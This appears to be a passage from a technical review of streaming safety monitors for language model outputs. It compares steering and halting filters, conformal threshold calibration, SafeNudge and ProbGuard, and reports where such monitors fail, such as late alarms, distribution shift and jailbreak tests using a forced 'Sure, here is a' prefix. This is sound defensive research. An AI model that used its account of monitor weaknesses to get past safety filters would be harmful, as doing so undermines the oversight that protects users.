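The steering filter first intervenes when the base model samples a token that lowers the value below c. A halting filter with the same scorer and threshold would stop the answer at that token. Neither filter changes the base model's output before then, so the limit on needless interventions also applies to false halts.

Einbinder and colleagues state the result only for steering, but it concerns the same event as the alarm of a halting filter. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define that alarm as the first step at which a safety score falls below a threshold. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which shares an author with Einbinder and colleagues' paper, uses a threshold on the value to abandon unpromising attempts at mathematics problems. When a Qwen model that solved 43 per cent of a set of olympiad problems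 abandoned nine attempts in ten, it was right on 91 per cent of those it finished, compared with 75 per cent for the best competing method.

After an alarm, a halting filter ends the answer, while a steering filter replaces the token and lets the answer continue. With c = 0.1, the steering filter can choose a replacement whose value is 0.12, which leaves the answer 88 per cent likely to end badly if the base model finishes it. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the filtered text is safe with a probability of at least c, provided its value starts above c, but here that guarantees only a 10 per cent chance of safety.

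With exact values, a halting filter would also stop every harmful answer eventually, because the value of a finished harmful text is zero. But it might do so only at the last token, after the user has read the rest, because the limit on false halts does not restrict how late a correct halt can come. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested an alarm based on repeated phrases, with thresholds calibrated at a 1 per cent level. The alarm caught between 50 and 78 per cent of failures in three language models after they had begun, but gave advance warning of only about 1 per cent. A learned forecast of harm may do better, because repetition is visible only once it occurs.

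### When the conditions fail

The proof assumes that the scorer gives the exact value, which Einbinder and colleagues' scorer does not. They found that its scores differed from the actual rate of safe answers by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the prompts and the position in the answer.

Some of the gap probably comes from the training. Unsafe answers are rare, so Einbinder and colleagues gave errors on them a weight of 0.7, against 0.3 for errors on safe answers. Without the other parts of the loss, these weights would turn a true 86 per cent chance of safety into a score of 72 per cent. The scorer was much better at ranking, and scored a safe answer above an unsafe one about 95 per cent of the time.

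The value must also describe the model generating the text. Kavumba and colleagues' forecast labels average the continuations of four models, so even a scorer that learned them perfectly would not produce a martingale for any one of the four. The running maximum in Constitutional Classifiers can't be a martingale either, because it never falls.

Finally, the formula requires p, the share of safe answers, for each prompt. A developer can estimate p for prompts collected in advance by sampling many answers to each, but not for prompts that users have yet to send.

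### Setting the threshold from data

Because of these problems, Einbinder and colleagues choose c with conformal risk control, a statistical method from 2022, instead of the formula. The base model answers a fresh set of prompts, and they keep the answers that a judge rates as safe and record the lowest score at any token in each. The filter would have disturbed an answer exactly when this minimum is below c.

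With 999 safe answers and a target of 5 per cent, the method would set c to the highest value that leaves no more than 49 of the minima below it. The minimum for the next safe answer then has at most a 5 per cent chance of falling below c. Each answer contributes only its minimum, however many tokens it has, so the method accounts for repeated testing without assuming anything about how the scores within an answer depend on one another.

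The method would hold false alarms to 5 per cent even if the scores had nothing to do with safety, but the filter would then catch only about 5 per cent of harmful answers. A better scorer allows a higher threshold at the same rate of false alarms.

Schirmer and colleagues set the threshold of their halting filter in the same way. Their formula looks different, but it allows the same 49 minima out of 999. They cite none of the steering methods, but both papers credit conformal risk control, so the resemblance between steering and halting on this point comes from a shared source in statistics.

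The 5 per cent is an average over the calibration sets a developer might collect, and an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version that holds for, say, 95 per cent of such sets. Sadhuka and colleagues calculate that, with a guarantee of this kind, getting a usable threshold takes 59 successful examples for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1 per cent.

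Schirmer and colleagues tested their thresholds on FineHarm, the dataset Li and colleagues built for their Streaming Content Monitor, and on conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. False alarms stayed within the target on both. On FineHarm, the filter used that monitor as its scorer and caught nearly all the harmful answers. On the conversations, it used Llama Guard, a general moderation model, and caught fewer than 80 per cent of the harmful ones at every setting, so controlling false alarms does not make up for a weak scorer.

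All these guarantees require later prompts to resemble the calibration prompts. Suppose 95 per cent of the safe calibration answers are about everyday matters and 5 per cent are about drugs and overdoses. The filter stops 0.1 per cent of the first kind and 18 per cent of the second, or about 1 per cent overall. If a hospital uses the same scorer and threshold, and half of its harmless questions are about drugs and overdoses, the rate of false halts rises to about 9 per cent.

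A change in the number of harmful answers does not weaken the guarantee on false alarms, because the calibration uses only safe answers. This is an advantage over a fixed threshold of 0.5, which can perform badly when harmful answers are much rarer in use than in training. A developer can also calibrate the threshold on harmful answers to limit the share that the filter misses, as Schirmer and colleagues did for wrong answers in mathematics. That guarantee would be fragile against jailbreaks, because attackers look for text unlike anything in the calibration set.

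### Value filtering against Controlled Decoding and ARGS

Einbinder and colleagues tested Controlled Decoding and their own filter with the same scorer. The table shows the share of answers that a language model judged harmless and the share of the base model's answers that the filter left unchanged.

| Prompts | Unsteered | Controlled Decoding | Value filter | Unchanged by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
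| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 44% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 12% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 31% |

Controlled Decoding changed every answer. The filter's lead in harmlessness is less impressive because Controlled Decoding ran at the weakest of its five settings, while the filter's thresholds allowed it to disturb 45, 85 and 65 per cent of safe answers on the three sets.

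The comparison across all settings is fairer and also includes ARGS, run with the value scorer instead of its usual reward model. At a given level of harmlessness, the filter's answers stayed closer in meaning to the base model's than the answers from either of the other methods did. Helpfulness was about the same or slightly better, except on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the filter had no advantage. The judge counted a refusal as unhelpful even when the request was harmful, so a filter that works as intended will lose some helpfulness. The same language model labelled the training data and judged the results, so its mistakes favour the filter.

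A hard threshold tolerates small errors well. In the three-token example with c = 0.5, errors of up to 0.29 in any of the scores would change nothing, while any error that differs between tokens changes Controlled Decoding's probabilities. When Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the scores, the filter still gave more harmless answers than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. But the filter, like halting, depends on the level of the scores. A scorer that halved every value would put all three tokens below 0.5.

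The strictest setting, with a 5 per cent target for false alarms, is the most informative for halting. At that setting, the filter changed 17 per cent of the answers to the HH-RLHF prompts. If it changed 5 per cent of the safe answers, as intended, then it also changed about 12 of the roughly 15 harmful answers in every 100. Yet 83 per cent of the answers were harmless with the filter, no better than the 84 per cent without it.

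The filter apparently detected most of the harmful answers but failed to repair them. The low threshold may fully explain this, since it lets through replacements that are nearly as bad, or the alarm may have come after the harmful text had already appeared. A filter that halts generation would have prevented most of the harm in the first case but would also have been too late in the second.

Individual examples show the filter both succeeding and failing. When a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model started to give advice about heists, and the filter turned the answer towards learning about gemstones. The base model declined a request about Molotov cocktails, but with the filter it went on to describe one.

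Even a 5 per cent false alarm rate would be far too high for a product. Anthropic's 2026 system refused 0.05 per cent of user traffic. To guarantee a rate that low, the conformal method needs at least 1,999 safe calibration answers, and Einbinder and colleagues had at most about 860.

### Redirecting an answer after the alarm

A program can also intervene once, more forcefully than by replacing single tokens but less drastically than by halting. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) describes one such method, SafeNudge. A small classifier scores the base model's internal state at each token. When the score crosses a threshold, the program replaces the latest token with a hidden passage in which the model apologises for nearly writing something unsafe and promises a safe answer instead. The program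 then repeats the last few visible tokens so that the user sees continuous text.

SafeNudge has a clearer link to steering research than any of the halting filters. Fonseca and colleagues compare how they train their classifier to GeDi and FUDGE, and describe the method as a combination of controlled text generation and nudging. The paper came out in January 2025, the same month as Constitutional Classifiers.

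They tested it on 260 harmful requests and imitated a successful jailbreak by forcing Llama 3.1 8B to begin each answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a".

| Method | Unsafe answers | Perplexity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 55.4% | 5.4 | 0.22 |
| Modified FUDGE | 45.4% | 20.2 | 0.69 |
| SafeNudge | 25.0% | 6.6 | 0.30 |

The modified FUDGE in the table removes every candidate token that the classifier scores as too unsafe and rescales the rest. If no candidate passes, it uses the least unsafe one. This rule is almost the same as value-filtered decoding and came 16 months earlier, but it lacks the calibrated threshold and the proof. Einbinder and colleagues don't cite it. Its modest effect in the table is consistent with their own results at low thresholds.

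The nudge's effect depends on how readily the base model changes course in response. On a version of Llama without safety training, SafeNudge lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 82.7 to 72.3 per cent. A halting filter doesn't depend on the base model's response because it stops generation.

A false alarm should be less disruptive with SafeNudge than with halting, since the user still gets a complete answer. But with SafeNudge, the base model's score on a test of following ordinary instructions fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

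### ProbGuard's early forecast

In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to predict accurately, within the first few tokens, how likely an answer is to end unsafely. Like StreamGuard, their filter learns from rollouts. They cut an answer after 5 to 15 tokens, have the model that wrote it continue the opening 16 times, and use the share of unsafe endings as the label. The label therefore estimates that model's own value function, the quantity in Einbinder and colleagues' proof.

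ProbGuard takes an unusual input. At each step, it reads the probabilities of the base model's 50 most likely tokens rather than the tokens the model has written. It converts each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the lists, weighted by probability. If the base model starts with "Sure" but was almost as likely to start with "Sorry", ProbGuard's input reflects both words, while a filter that reads only the text receives just "Sure".

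Huang and colleagues compared the risk predicted after ten tokens with the rollouts. For Qwen3-8B on one set of prompts, ProbGuard's mean squared error was 0.014, a typical error of 12 percentage points. Qwen3Guard-Stream's was 0.115, or 34 points. But Qwen3Guard-Stream was not trained to forecast, so its low scores on harmless openings count as errors in this test.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the labels. When Huang and colleagues trained the same filter on ordinary tokens with the same rollout labels, the error was 0.016, almost as low as with probabilities. The probabilities helped somewhat more on Llama 3, where they lowered the error from 0.029 to 0.023. These gains are small, considering that they require access to the base model's probabilities.

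The forecast's error also fell very little as the text grew, from 0.017 after 5 tokens to 0.016 after 20. ProbGuard reads the prompt as well, and when the prompt is harmful, the request and the first few tokens probably largely determine whether the model will comply.

A single ProbGuard check after ten tokens cut the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak on Qwen3-8B from 46 to 0.75 per cent. Llama Guard 3, the best of the other filters, cut it to 2.4 per cent. Huang and colleagues don't report how often ProbGuard stops answers to harmless prompts, which matters because a filter that stopped every answer at the tenth token would cut the jailbreak success rate to zero on this test. They trained ProbGuard on 3,000 harmful prompts, so its calibration on everyday questions is unknown.

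A single check avoids the problem of repeated testing, but it can't catch an answer that turns harmful at the 500th token. To catch such answers, a developer would have to train ProbGuard on longer prefixes, run it throughout the answer, and set its threshold from the highest risk score that each harmless answer reaches.
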